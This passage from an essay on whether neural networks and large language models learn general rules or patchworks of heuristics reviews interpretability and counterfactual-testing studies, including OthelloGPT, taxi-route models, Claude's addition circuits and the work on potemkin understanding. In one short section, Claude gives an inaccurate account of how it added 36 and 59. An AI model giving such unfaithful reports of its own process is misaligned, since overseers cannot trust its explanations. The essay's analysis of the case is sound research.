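Linear probes trained to classify each disc as black or white had error rates above 20%, so Li and colleagues inferred that the network stored the board in a complicated form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that linear probes work well if they are trained to detect whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, used such probes to steer the network almost perfectly with simple edits. The network did represent the board in a simple form, relative to the player about to move rather than by color.

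The network's method for working out the board is less impressive. Researchers who analysed it in 2024 found a neuron that applied roughly this rule: if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. It is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct it. Other neurons recognised arrangements that make a move to one particular square legal. The game has 1,036 such arrangements, and neurons in just three layers recognised about three-quarters of them. The researchers thought the network was probably a large collection of local rules, though they couldn't rule out that it also used a more compact algorithm.

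*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) interprets the Othello experiments as showing that models can learn the rules of a system rather than memorise patterns. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences* (2026) cites later work as showing that the Othello network's world model is fragmented. These descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because the network uses a single internal board to choose its moves but fills in that board with hundreds of narrow rules. It apparently had to learn how trapping works square by square, rather than learning it once and applying it anywhere, as a person can.

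The model may not have had a better option. A person updates the previous board after each move. A transformer of this design passes each move through a fixed number of layers, and its early layers can't use the board position that later layers worked out for the previous move. The model also had 25 million parameters for a fairly simple game, so it had little need to use them efficiently.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

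Counting legal moves is a weak test for a world model, because illegal moves are easy to avoid when most moves are legal. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, devised stronger tests from a theorem about simple machines with a finite number of states. Two histories lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are possible after both. For example, if two taxi routes end at the same corner, a system with a map should accept the same directions after either one. Researchers can check this from the system's predictions alone.

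Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride was a starting point, a destination and a series of directions such as N, NW and E. The most accurate model, which had learned from random walks, chose legal turns 99% of the time. But the street map they drew from its routes had many streets that do not exist. The routes also got much worse when they forced the taxi off course for three-quarters of its moves. They concluded that the model was "very far from recovering the true street map of New ...".

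In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internal activity of a model trained on the random walks and found a good map of Manhattan. For 99.6% of the 4,516 intersections in the data, they could tell from this activity whether the taxi was there with at least 90% accuracy. They could also identify exactly which turns were legal at 99.4% of the intersections.

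They also tested whether the model used the map. They replaced the internal code for the taxi's position with the code for an intersection beside the destination, and the model then made the turn that would reach the destination from there. This worked at least once for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. Another part of the model encoded the direction of the destination. When they set this direction to north, the taxi went roughly north. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but had great trouble reaching distant destinations.

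The evidence about streets is weaker. The researchers inserted the code for an intersection, gave the model a turn to make, and checked which intersection's code grew most. The correct intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. Beckmann and colleagues call the map "highly faithful", which is a little generous on that measure, though the test was indirect and another method found the correct next intersection 89% of the time.

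Beckmann and colleagues attribute the model's turns onto nonexistent streets to errors in locating the taxi on its map. The model represents thousands of intersections in a few hundred dimensions, so their codes overlap. If the signal for the true position is weak, noise can make the code for another intersection stronger, and the model then picks a turn that is legal at that intersection instead. Many of these mistakes are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns have similar codes. The model also uses its recent positions and often recovers.

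The tests had made this kind of mistake more likely. A typical training ride began nine moves from its destination, but in the test used to draw the map, the typical distance was 32. Training had almost never included a taxi that was still far from its destination long after setting off, and in that situation the position signal became much weaker. About 8.5% of these rides included an illegal turn, and with forced detours 25.6% did. In one common kind of failure, removing the noise from the position signal eliminated 80% of the probability that the model gave to illegal turns. This shouldn't have helped so much if the map itself had been wrong.

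Beckmann and colleagues then repeated the test with pairs of routes that end at the same corner. In 94 of 146 pairs, the model failed to accept the same continuations after both routes. Yet its internal activity represented the taxi at the correct corner for both routes in every pair. The test measured how hard the complete rides were as well as whether the two routes led to the same place on the map.

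Vafa and colleagues were therefore right about the behaviour but, at least for this model, probably wrong about the cause. Understanding has to work in new cases, and the model still loses track of its position on long rides with unexpected turns. The detour test exposed this weakness before anyone had examined the model's internals.

### Planets without gravity

The Manhattan model had a map it couldn't always use. A model of planetary orbits seems to have lacked the general law altogether. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated solar systems until it could predict accurately where the planets would go next. They then gave it some additional training to predict the forces on the planets. If it had organised the orbits around Newton's law,

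$$F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ the distance between them and $G$ a constant, it should have learned this easily. Its forces were badly wrong. When the researchers looked for a formula that fitted them, they got a meaningless one, and a different one for each sample of solar systems.

It is not very surprising that a network can predict planets' positions without having learned the law of gravity, since continuing one of Kepler's ellipses is enough to find where a planet will be next month. Newton's law is needed for other questions, such as what would happen if the sun were twice as heavy. The training included no such questions, so the ability to answer them would have improved the network's training performance only slightly.

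This was again a test of behaviour, and the taxi model shows how such a test can miss something that is present inside. But the failure also appears to depend partly on the training setup. In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues had a transformer predict continuous coordinates instead of choosing from a list of tokens, and added noise to the positions it saw. It then learned to fit ellipses. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it could no longer use the easier method of fitting a curve to a long history, and they found representations of Newton's forces inside it. They were able to choose this restriction because they already knew which law they wanted the network to learn.

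### What carries over to large models

All these networks learned by adjusting their weights to predict a missing or next symbol. One found a compact method for addition, and another memorised a table because it found no pattern there. The Othello network combined hundreds of local rules into a single board. The training method alone therefore doesn't determine whether a network learns a rule or a patchwork. The result also depends on the task, the variety of the examples (as in the regression experiment), the network's design and settings such as weight decay.

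These results refute two general claims about language models. The first is that a system trained to predict sequences can learn only which symbols tend to occur together. The Othello network contradicts this, because its moves depend on a board that never appears in its training data. The second is that accurate prediction must come from the law behind the data, which the orbit model contradicts. Neither claim can be true of prediction in general if it is false of these networks, so both refutations apply to large models.

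The experiments do not show how often a large language model finds rules. Nanda and colleagues warned that larger models use more circuits for harder tasks, and analyzing a single circuit had already taken them a great deal of manual work. Their network trained on the same 3,800 or so sums up to 40,000 times, while a language model usually sees a passage once or a few times. The Othello data contained only legal moves, whereas text from the internet contains wrong answers to sums as well as right ones, and a model trained to predict it has to give some probability to both.

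Scale could favour either general methods or local rules, because more varied examples favour a general method over a list of special cases, but a bigger network also has more room for local rules. Beckmann and Queloz argue that large models contain both general circuits and cruder heuristics. If so, it makes little sense to ask whether a model as a whole has rules or patterns.

The researchers also had the advantage of knowing what a circle, an Othello board and a map of Manhattan look like, and they still made mistakes. A search for black and white discs missed a board that the network had stored as "mine" and "yours". For most of what a large language model can talk about, nobody has a correct description to compare with its internal representations. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a rule is absent. It is much more informative to find a representation, edit it and correctly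 predict how the answers will change.

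## What is found inside large language models

When researchers have no known rule or map to look for in a large model, they begin by breaking its internal activity into features, pieces that each seem to represent one thing. They then suppress or amplify a feature and check whether the model's answers change as expected.

### Finding a feature and testing it

At each point in a text, a layer of the network passes on a long list of numbers. These numbers work like coordinates, and moving in a particular direction means more of a particular thing. In Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, one direction stood for the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz describe how it was active when a text named or described the bridge, in several languages, and when the model received a picture of it. A direction for bridges in general would also have been active in these cases, so the researchers checked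 that this one reached its highest values only for the Golden Gate Bridge.

They then forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form. Claude normally said it had none, but now it said it was the Golden Gate Bridge. So the feature affects what the model writes. But the model would never reach ten times the maximum by itself, and suppressing a feature that is already active gives better evidence of how the model normally works.

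Features are hard to find in single neurons because a network represents far more things than it has neurons, so most neurons respond to several unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training a second network to imitate much of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The imitation has 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. They labeled features by reading the texts that activated them, then traced which features activated which others for a particular prompt. The resulting diagram describes the imitation, so they tested it by suppressing the same features in Claude itself.

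When Claude is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answers "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude both worked out that the state is Texas and used a memorised link from Dallas to Austin. In the first route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced. In effect, the researchers asked what would be true if Dallas were in California, which is Woodward's test of understanding carried out inside the network.

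### A diagnosis

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the medical case of a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98 and her liver enzymes were slightly raised. When asked which one other symptom to check for, Claude suggested visual disturbances, with protein in the urine as its second choice. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy not named in the prompt.

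The diagram showed the patient's symptoms activating a group of features for preeclampsia, which in turn activated features for other symptoms of preeclampsia. Claude could instead have reached "visual disturbances" by word association, since "pregnant" and "blood pressure" presumably often appear near that phrase in medical texts. A smaller group of features in the diagram represented disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the features for its other symptoms faded and Claude's first choice became decreased appetite, a common symptom of the gallbladder disorders.

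This is good evidence that the answer depended on the disease and not just on the words in the prompt. It is less clear how well Claude weighed the symptoms. Pregnancy contributed most to the preeclampsia features, followed by blood pressure, and the rest contributed only weakly. That is roughly what one would hope for, but a model that linked preeclampsia to any pregnant woman with a headache would have given the same answer here. Repeating the experiment with normal blood pressure would help show whether Claude weighed the symptoms or relied on this simpler association.

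The case was also a textbook one. In a harder case, a 45-year-old man had fatigue, shortness of breath and swollen ankles, and Claude suggested asking about chest pain. This is a good question because it helps distinguish heart failure from a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. But hardly any of the listed symptoms fed into Claude's features for loss of blood flow, and Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether Claude had compared the two conditions. They think Claude uses many rules of thumb at once in such cases, some sounder than others.

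Even in the first case, what Claude had learned about preeclampsia and eyesight was specific to that disease and would not help with a torn aorta. A procedure that works for any content would be better evidence of understanding, and arithmetic is the easiest place to look for one.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 in two ways at once. One set of features estimates the total as near 92, from a number near 36 and another near 60. The other uses only the last digits. Since 6 and 9 make 15, the answer must end in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

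Neither half could do the sum alone, but together they give the exact answer as long as the estimate is off by less than five. An estimate of 89 would have led to 85, the nearest number ending in 5. A child who forgets to carry the one also gets 85, so a wrong answer would not necessarily show which method produced it.

The features are also active in text that contains no written sums. One of them, for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, was active in a list of academic references. The list cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose volumes are numbered so that adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year, here 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998. The original feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to calculate when an observation would end. The feature is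 abstract in the sense that it applies the same rule in very different contexts.

Claude was wrong, however, about its own method. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the answer again in that conversation and found the same two pathways as before. They attribute this to Claude having learned to describe addition from texts in which people describe it, and having learned to add by a separate route. The false explanation doesn't count against Claude's ability to add, but it means that a correct explanation from Claude is weak evidence about how it reached an answer.

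### Turning August into a number

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports an even more general method in Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers asked it questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Llama represents the months around a circle, and the small network that learned modular addition had used circles to add, so the obvious guess was that Llama moves six places around the circle from August to February.

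When Llama is asked which month comes six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then turns 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues showed this by copying part of the model's internal state from one question to another. When they copied the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer "February", whatever the question was. When they copied from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, it tended to answer 14. Over 60% of the copies from months into sums produced the expected number, if one counts answers of 114 as 14, and none produced the name of a month.

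The same mechanism handles weekdays, hours and plain addition. It depends heavily on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the neurons in one layer. When Feucht and colleagues switched these off, Llama's accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 95% to 24%. When they switched off all the others in that layer, accuracy fell only to 86%.

The neurons work in groups, and each group places the total on a circle of a different size. On a circle with ten positions, 14 is in the same place as 4, 24 and 34. A circle with twenty positions rules out 4 and 24, and one with fifty rules out 34. Two neurons register only whether the total is odd or even. Without them, the model gave more probability to neighbouring numbers, such as 13 and 15 when the answer was 14.

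This is probably the clearest case yet of a large model using one compact method across several subjects, though it is incomplete. For offsets of up to a year, Llama answered 82% of the questions about months correctly, and most of its mistakes came when the answer passed December. It also gave the wrong month for "twenty months after October". When the researchers copied the internal state from such failures into a sum, the model gave the correct total (30 in the October example) 63% of the time. The model had often added correctly but failed to turn the total back into a month.

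Feucht and colleagues did not study how that last step works. Llama was surprisingly bad at finding remainders after dividing by 12 when asked to do so explicitly, although finding such a remainder is how 14 becomes February. The totals in the month questions never exceeded 36, so a short memorised list of numbers and months would be enough. The model may therefore compute the total and look up the month.

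### A bag of heuristics

Two years earlier, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that Llama 3, the previous version of the same model, does arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules. This sounds like the opposite of the later finding.

About 200 neurons in each of the model's later layers were enough for it to do arithmetic well. Most of them responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. For example, one neuron was active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raised the probability of numbers in that range. Given 226 − 68, it made the right answer, 158, slightly more likely, along with many wrong ones. Other neurons responded to an even first number, or to a number within some range. The model's answer came from the combined effect of many such rules. Nikankin and colleagues could match 91%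 of the important neurons to such a rule. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, the model's accuracy on problems where that rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points.

These findings conflict less than the names suggest. A neuron that responds to even totals follows a narrow rule, but it is part of a general method when other neurons supply what it leaves out. The method is general only if the rules together cover every case. Claude's estimate and its last digit combine to give the correct total, provided that the estimate is close enough.

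On the problems Llama 3 got wrong, its rules gave the right answer less total support. Nikankin and colleagues had suspected that too few rules applied to these problems, but on average slightly more rules applied to them than to those it got right. Someone adding in columns can make a mistake by forgetting to carry, but not because the evidence for the right digit was a little weak.

The two groups also studied different parts of arithmetic and of the network. Feucht and colleagues studied addition, with numbers up to 100, mainly in one layer. Nikankin and colleagues studied all four operations, with numbers and answers up to 1,000, across half the network, and found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation mattered only for that operation. A model could easily combine a tidy method for small sums with a messier collection of rules for other arithmetic. That would fit both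 sets of results, though nobody has shown it directly.

### Circuits that compete

A model can also contain a sound procedure without following it. Queloz and Beckmann describe work that found a circuit for judging arguments by their logical form. If all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions, then some apples are institutions, assuming that there are any apples. Models were less likely to accept this argument than an equally valid argument that apples are fruits. The logic circuit judged both arguments correctly, but mechanisms that respond to the content's believability outweighed it.

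Another team found something similar in models that failed to balance brackets. The models contained reliable mechanisms for the task, but unreliable ones overrode them. When the researchers amplified the reliable mechanisms, accuracy rose from around zero to nearly 100%. The models already had the rule, so it would have been wrong to infer from their failures that they lacked it.

Success can mislead in the same way. In another experiment described by Queloz and Beckmann, researchers trained GPT-2 to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. It did so reliably, but partly by using the names of actors mentioned in the reviews. Replacing one actor's name with another's often reversed its classification.

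A model may have more than one circuit for the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied how GPT-2 completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They searched for a small set of connections that could do this with all the others switched off, then searched again while penalising connections from the first set. The first set had 1,158 connections and the second had 1,289, out of roughly 32,500 in the network. Both chose the right name every time, and they had only 96 connections in common.

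Further searches produced twenty such sets, with less and less in common. One search got down to three connections, and when the researchers ruled out any one of them, they could still find another set that worked. Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit found for a task is one of many, and that calling it *the* mechanism is a mistake.

That seems right as a warning, but the experiment doesn't quite show that GPT-2 normally has several spare procedures running. When the researchers removed only the first set, the network chose the right name just 46% of the time, no better than chance, even though 1,193 of the second set's connections remained. Either the 96 shared connections matter a great deal, or the second set works only when the rest of the network doesn't interfere. The search itself might also explain part of the result, because picking the best connections from tens of thousands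 is a little like training a new network. The test is also fairly easy, since three connections can pass it by ranking "Mary" above "John".

### A definition built from circuits

Queloz and Beckmann use findings like these to define understanding for AI. They call circuitry "sound" if it meets two conditions. Its internal states must correspond, and not by accident, to the parts of a subject and how those parts depend on one another. It must also use that correspondence in a way that would give reliably correct answers over a stated range of cases. By their definition, a model understands what it is doing in a given case if the case activates sound circuitry, and that circuitry is applied correctly and controls the output.

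Each condition rules out some cases. GPT-2's use of actors' names fails the first, because an actor's name has no real bearing on whether a review is favourable. The taxi model had a good map but applied it badly on long detours. The logic circuit gave correct verdicts but did not control the model's answer. Queloz and Beckmann therefore distinguish the depth of a model's understanding from its "hold". Depth depends on how accurate and general the circuitry is, and hold depends on how reliably that circuitry governs what the model does. A model with shallow understanding and a firm hold can perform as unevenly as one with deep understanding and a weak hold.

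They also name two mistakes people make when interpreting a model's internals. The localisation fallacy is to find a sound circuit that is active in some cases but not others, and conclude that the model doesn't understand the others. A different circuit could be handling those cases. The heuristic exclusion fallacy is to conclude that there was no understanding behind an answer because a crude rule of thumb contributed to it. Claude's estimate of 92, for example, is crude but forms half of a method that works.

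These warnings are fair, but they could also make the claim that a model understands very hard to refute. A defender can always reply that another circuit might be active when one is idle, or that a crude rule might be part of something better. Since the possibility of another sound circuit is no evidence that it exists, someone who claims that a model understands still has to find the circuit or show that the crude rules combine into something reliable, as Lindsey and colleagues did for the sum.

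A deflationist, who would describe models only in statistical terms, can reply that all this just redefines "understanding". Queloz and Beckmann say openly that they are re-engineering the concept. They no longer expect understanding to be in one place in the mind, or people who can do something to usually be able to explain it. A critic may feel that this leaves little of the concept, since a thermometer would then understand temperature: the height of its mercury corresponds to the temperature, not by accident, and controls the reading.

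Queloz and Beckmann could answer that a thermometer's understanding would have almost no depth, since it tracks only one quantity. But then whether something counts as understanding depends mostly on depth, and they don't say how much is enough. The critic also has a practical point, because using the word "understanding" can lead people to assume that a model that explains a drug's dosage correctly will also calculate it correctly.

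An experiment can distinguish a model that links Dallas to Austin through Texas from one that has only memorised the pair, whatever we call the first process.

### What changes with size

Queloz and Beckmann list three reasons from recent research to expect larger models to rely more on general methods. A larger network is less likely to get stuck on a poor solution during training. Simple solutions also take up a larger share of all the settings that fit its training data. Finally, it has room to learn procedures for rare tasks, which common tasks crowd out in a smaller network. The third reason suggests that scale could help most with subjects that have few examples, like the obscure tax rule.

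Lindsey and colleagues have some direct evidence that Claude represents some meaning independently of any particular language. They asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that it used largely the same features in all three. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", taken from an English prompt, Claude gave a suitable synonym in each language. They then compared the features active for whole paragraphs and their translations, using unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, and the difference was especially large between English and Chinese, which don't share an alphabet. The bigger model therefore represented more of the paragraphs' meaning independently of the words. But this compares only two models, and both still had features for particular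 languages near the input and output.

The patchwork of rules of thumb is still present in a larger model, however. Nikankin and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, nearly nine times as many as the one described above, and switching off the relevant rules damaged its arithmetic too.

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks get larger and better, their representations become more alike, even when one network has learned from text and another from pictures. They attributed this to the networks all modelling the same world. If they are right, this would seriously challenge the view that a language model knows only about words, because a network trained on pictures has no words to imitate.

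But it is hard to measure how alike two networks are. A similarity score can go up simply because the networks are bigger, so it means little without a baseline such as the unrelated paragraphs that Lindsey and colleagues used. Real similarity also needs explaining. Llama has circles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 positions, and earlier studies had found circles of the same sizes in other language models. The shared sizes come from the models' training on text by people, who write numbers in tens, and not from anything about quantities themselves. Two models can therefore agree because both have learned a fact about the world, a human convention or the same common mistake.

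All of this evidence comes from models that are small or old by 2026 standards. Even for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that the cases they published are successes, and that even these show a small fraction of what the model was doing. Each diagram explains one token of an answer. The method also does not explain how the model decides which earlier words to attend to, which is a large part of how a transformer works, and it missed a step of this kind in the French version of the question about "small". The published cases therefore show that a large model can contain abstract, general procedures, but they don't show how many of its answers come from such procedures.

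Queloz and Beckmann reply that one can judge how a model handles one kind of task without taking the whole model apart, and note that companies increasingly publish some such evidence when they release a new model. Their reply is reasonable for a task as well defined as adding two numbers. For most tasks, and without access to a model's weights, one can only change the question and see whether the answer changes as it should.

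## Tests that set the rule against the familiar pattern

Changing a question tests for the rule only if the rule and the familiar pattern give different answers. A model that adds and a model that has only seen a lot of sums will both answer 89 to 27 + 62. An experimenter can tell them apart by saying that the numbers are in base 9. Seven and two then make 10 (one nine and no units), so the model that adds writes 0 and carries 1. The next column, with 2, 6 and the carried 1, also makes 10, and the answer is 100. A model that follows the familiar decimal pattern will still answer 89, which isn't a valid number in base 9 because the base has no digit 9.

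### Old tasks with a changed premise

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed a premise in each of eleven familiar tasks. GPT-4 got nearly all two-digit sums right in base 10 and far fewer in base 9. It could usually give the next number in base 9, so it hadn't simply missed the instruction. It also did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in 9 and 11. Carrying works the same way in every base, so a model with one general method should have done about equally well in bases 8 and 9. But GPT-4 still solved a fair number of the altered problems, so it wasn't only reciting.

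Science News' *Why large language models aren’t headed toward humanlike understanding* describes a similar test by Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell. If abcd turns into abce, what does ijkl turn into? People and models agree on ijkm. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, for example by swapping b and u. In that alphabet b follows t, so qrst turns into qrsb, while anyone who goes by the usual order will say qrsu. People still did well, but every GPT model tested did worse than before. Mitchell thinks doing the right thing in a new situation is the core of understanding, so she sees this as a failure to understand.

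In a 2024 reply, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu blamed GPT-4's failures on poor counting instead. Finding a letter's neighbour in a shuffled alphabet requires keeping track of positions in a list. When they let GPT-4 write and run short programs to do the counting, it could solve the altered puzzles too. The model still had to work out what to count, so it must have grasped what the puzzle required.

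In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 school mathematics problems into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. Several small models lost a few points, while GPT-4o's score hardly changed. So GPT-4o can't have depended on remembering the published problems and their answers.

GSM-Symbolic also reports results on math problems with added clauses that sound relevant but don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. On problems like this, one small model's score fell by about 65 percentage points and GPT-4o's by about 32. The score of o1-preview, the first model OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, fell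 by 17.5.

In most schoolbook problems, every number is meant to be used. A model that habitually uses every number would do well on ordinary problems without working out how each one relates to the question. The mistake could also come from a reasonable reading of the problem, since a person who mentions small kiwis might want them left out. But o1-preview made the mistake less often than the other models, which suggests that a more careful solver could avoid most of these errors.

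All the models in these studies are at least two years old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### Languages invented for the test

Training data probably includes some base-9 arithmetic. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) wanted rules that were unlikely to appear in any model's training data. They described invented languages in plain English, gave no example of a finished answer, and chose rules that go against normal English. They challenged the claim that everything a model writes can be explained by which symbols tend to occur together, which they call the strong stochastic parrot hypothesis.

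They tried five settings. One was GPT-4o, although their table of models lists the older GPT-4. Two used the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with and without its "thinking" mode, in which it writes out steps before answering. The other two were OLMo 2 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 that Meta had trained only to predict text. Each setting produced 50 answers for each rule.

In one prompt, the researchers listed pairs of letters that are very rare in English, such as QJ and VX, and asked for a story in a language built from them. In another, they gave the same list but asked for a story in English. A model that merely echoes the unusual parts of its prompt would use the pairs about equally often in both stories.

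In a second test, the models had to write English with an extra, irrelevant verb in each clause, marked by the ending -qw. One version also required the extra verb to be unrelated to the main one, which goes against a strong pattern in ordinary English, where neighbouring verbs usually have related meanings. "I walksqw run to the park" is an acceptable answer without that requirement, and "Birds chirped twerkqw in the trees" is acceptable with it.

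| Setting | Rare pairs, English wanted | Rare pairs, new language wanted | Verb similarity, any extra verb | Verb similarity, unrelated verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 56.6% | 0.91 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3, thinking | 2.1% | 62.9% | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3, no thinking | 4.2% | 39.6% | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.6% | 70.7% | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3 | 0% | 0.04% | 0.87 | 0.34 |

These are medians. The percentages are shares of all the letter pairs in the story, except for Llama and for Qwen without thinking, where they are shares of all the letter pairs in everything the model wrote. Verbs with very similar meanings score close to 1 and unrelated ones close to 0.

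The letter pairs rule out mere echoing in every setting except Llama, where the results for the two prompts were not statistically distinguishable. They rule out little else, because a model told to write English will do so, and a model that strings listed pairs together at random will score high with a meaningless story.

The verbs are better evidence. To choose an unrelated verb, the model needs some measure of how close two meanings are, and it has to use that measure in a way that predicting ordinary text never rewards. A sceptic could say that an unrelated verb is just an improbable one, but even then the model has to reverse its usual statistics to follow a one-sentence instruction. The models were less reliable on the grammar. GPT-4o wrote "The king lovedqw sleep his daughter dearly", wrongly putting the ending on "loved", the verb that carries the meaning, and the researchers haven't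 yet counted slips of this kind. In the first version, Llama correctly marked only 68 of the about 1,000 verbs required across 50 stories of 20 sentences.

The hardest test was a translation into digits and punctuation marks. The prompt spelled out the numbers as words, so the model couldn't copy the answer from it. "Her mother's cat was happy" should become

$$\underbrace{354}_{\text{her}}\;0\;\underbrace{756}_{\text{mother's}}\;0\;\underbrace{8}_{\text{cat}}\;0\;\underbrace{95!}_{\text{was happy}}\;\text{-}$$

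where 0 is the space and the dash ends the sentence. The digit 5 turns "he" into "she" and a father into a mother, but after a verb it marks the past tense. Possession is 4 after a pronoun and 6 after anything else.

With thinking on, Qwen's answers had a median similarity of 0.65 to the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a few were exactly right. Several near misses left out the 4, which turned "her mother's cat" into "she mother's cat". GPT-4o scored 0.06. OLMo and Llama scored 0, although OLMo had scored 85.6% on a standard instruction-following test. The researchers searched eight large collections of training text for phrases from the rules and answers and found no relevant match.

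In an easier translation task with letters, all five settings came closer to the correct answer than random strings did. However, a model that simply copied the question would probably have passed too, because the correct answer shares several word stems with the question.

The exact translations into digits are hard to explain by which symbols usually go together, since 756 doesn't usually stand for "mother's". This is strong evidence against the claim that a language model only recombines sequences it has observed, but it doesn't address the separate claim that text alone cannot supply meaning.

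Zimmerman and colleagues offer an existence proof, for which a few clear successes are enough, and they don't claim that the models reason or understand as people do. They looked only at outputs, so they can't say whether a model that failed had no grasp of the rule or had trouble writing such odd strings. Their report is the first of two planned, and a copying error left one of its tests with two different wordings instead of three.

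### Explaining a rhyme and then breaking it

A model can also fail to follow a rule that it has just stated correctly. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4o and the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line of a verse rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. GPT-4o explained the scheme clearly, but when it had to write in it, it produced words that didn't rhyme. When asked about the result, it seemed to recognise that the words didn't rhyme.

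Mancoridis and colleagues use such cases to question what exams can show about models. An exam covers a tiny part of a subject, and it works for people because they misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a teacher can detect the mistake with a question or two.

They make this precise by treating an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that labels every possible example as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is $f^*$. A set of questions $S$ is a "keystone" if, for every interpretation that a person might have,

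$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = f^*.$$

No person who misunderstands the concept can answer every question in $S$ correctly, but a model could answer them all while misunderstanding the concept in a way no human does. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time when asked to write an example of it, and 40% of the time when asked to edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. They were also wrong about whether an example fitted the concept a little over a quarter of the time, which the paper reports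 as an error score of 0.55 on a scale where pure guessing scores 1.

So a correct definition is weak evidence that a model can use the concept. One explanation is that definitions are common on the internet, and a model can reproduce one much as LOOK-UP produces a listed distance. But the models were also inconsistent in judging their own examples. The researchers had each model write an example, such as a slant rhyme (a near-rhyme), and later asked the same model whether its example was one. A model with a mistaken but stable idea of slant rhyme would have answered consistently. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61.

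The weak point of this work is the assumption that people who can define a concept can also use it. Students often recite definitions they can't use, which Turing called learning "parrot fashion". Mancoridis and colleagues concede that they wouldn't trust a student's definition of the quadratic formula until the student had applied it a few times. They therefore tried counting only models that had also classified several examples correctly, but these models did only modestly better on further questions. They didn't give people the same tests, though, and relied on examples of mistakes that they thought nobody who understood the concept would make. That seems right for a rhyme scheme, but it is less clear for the Reddit posts in which the models had to spot psychological biases, because the correct answers there depended on experts' judgment.

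### The Tower of Hanoi

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With $N$ discs this takes at least $2^N - 1$ moves. An experimenter can therefore make the puzzle as long as they like by adding discs, without changing the rule, and a model that has only memorised solutions to the small versions will soon face versions for which it has no memorised solution.

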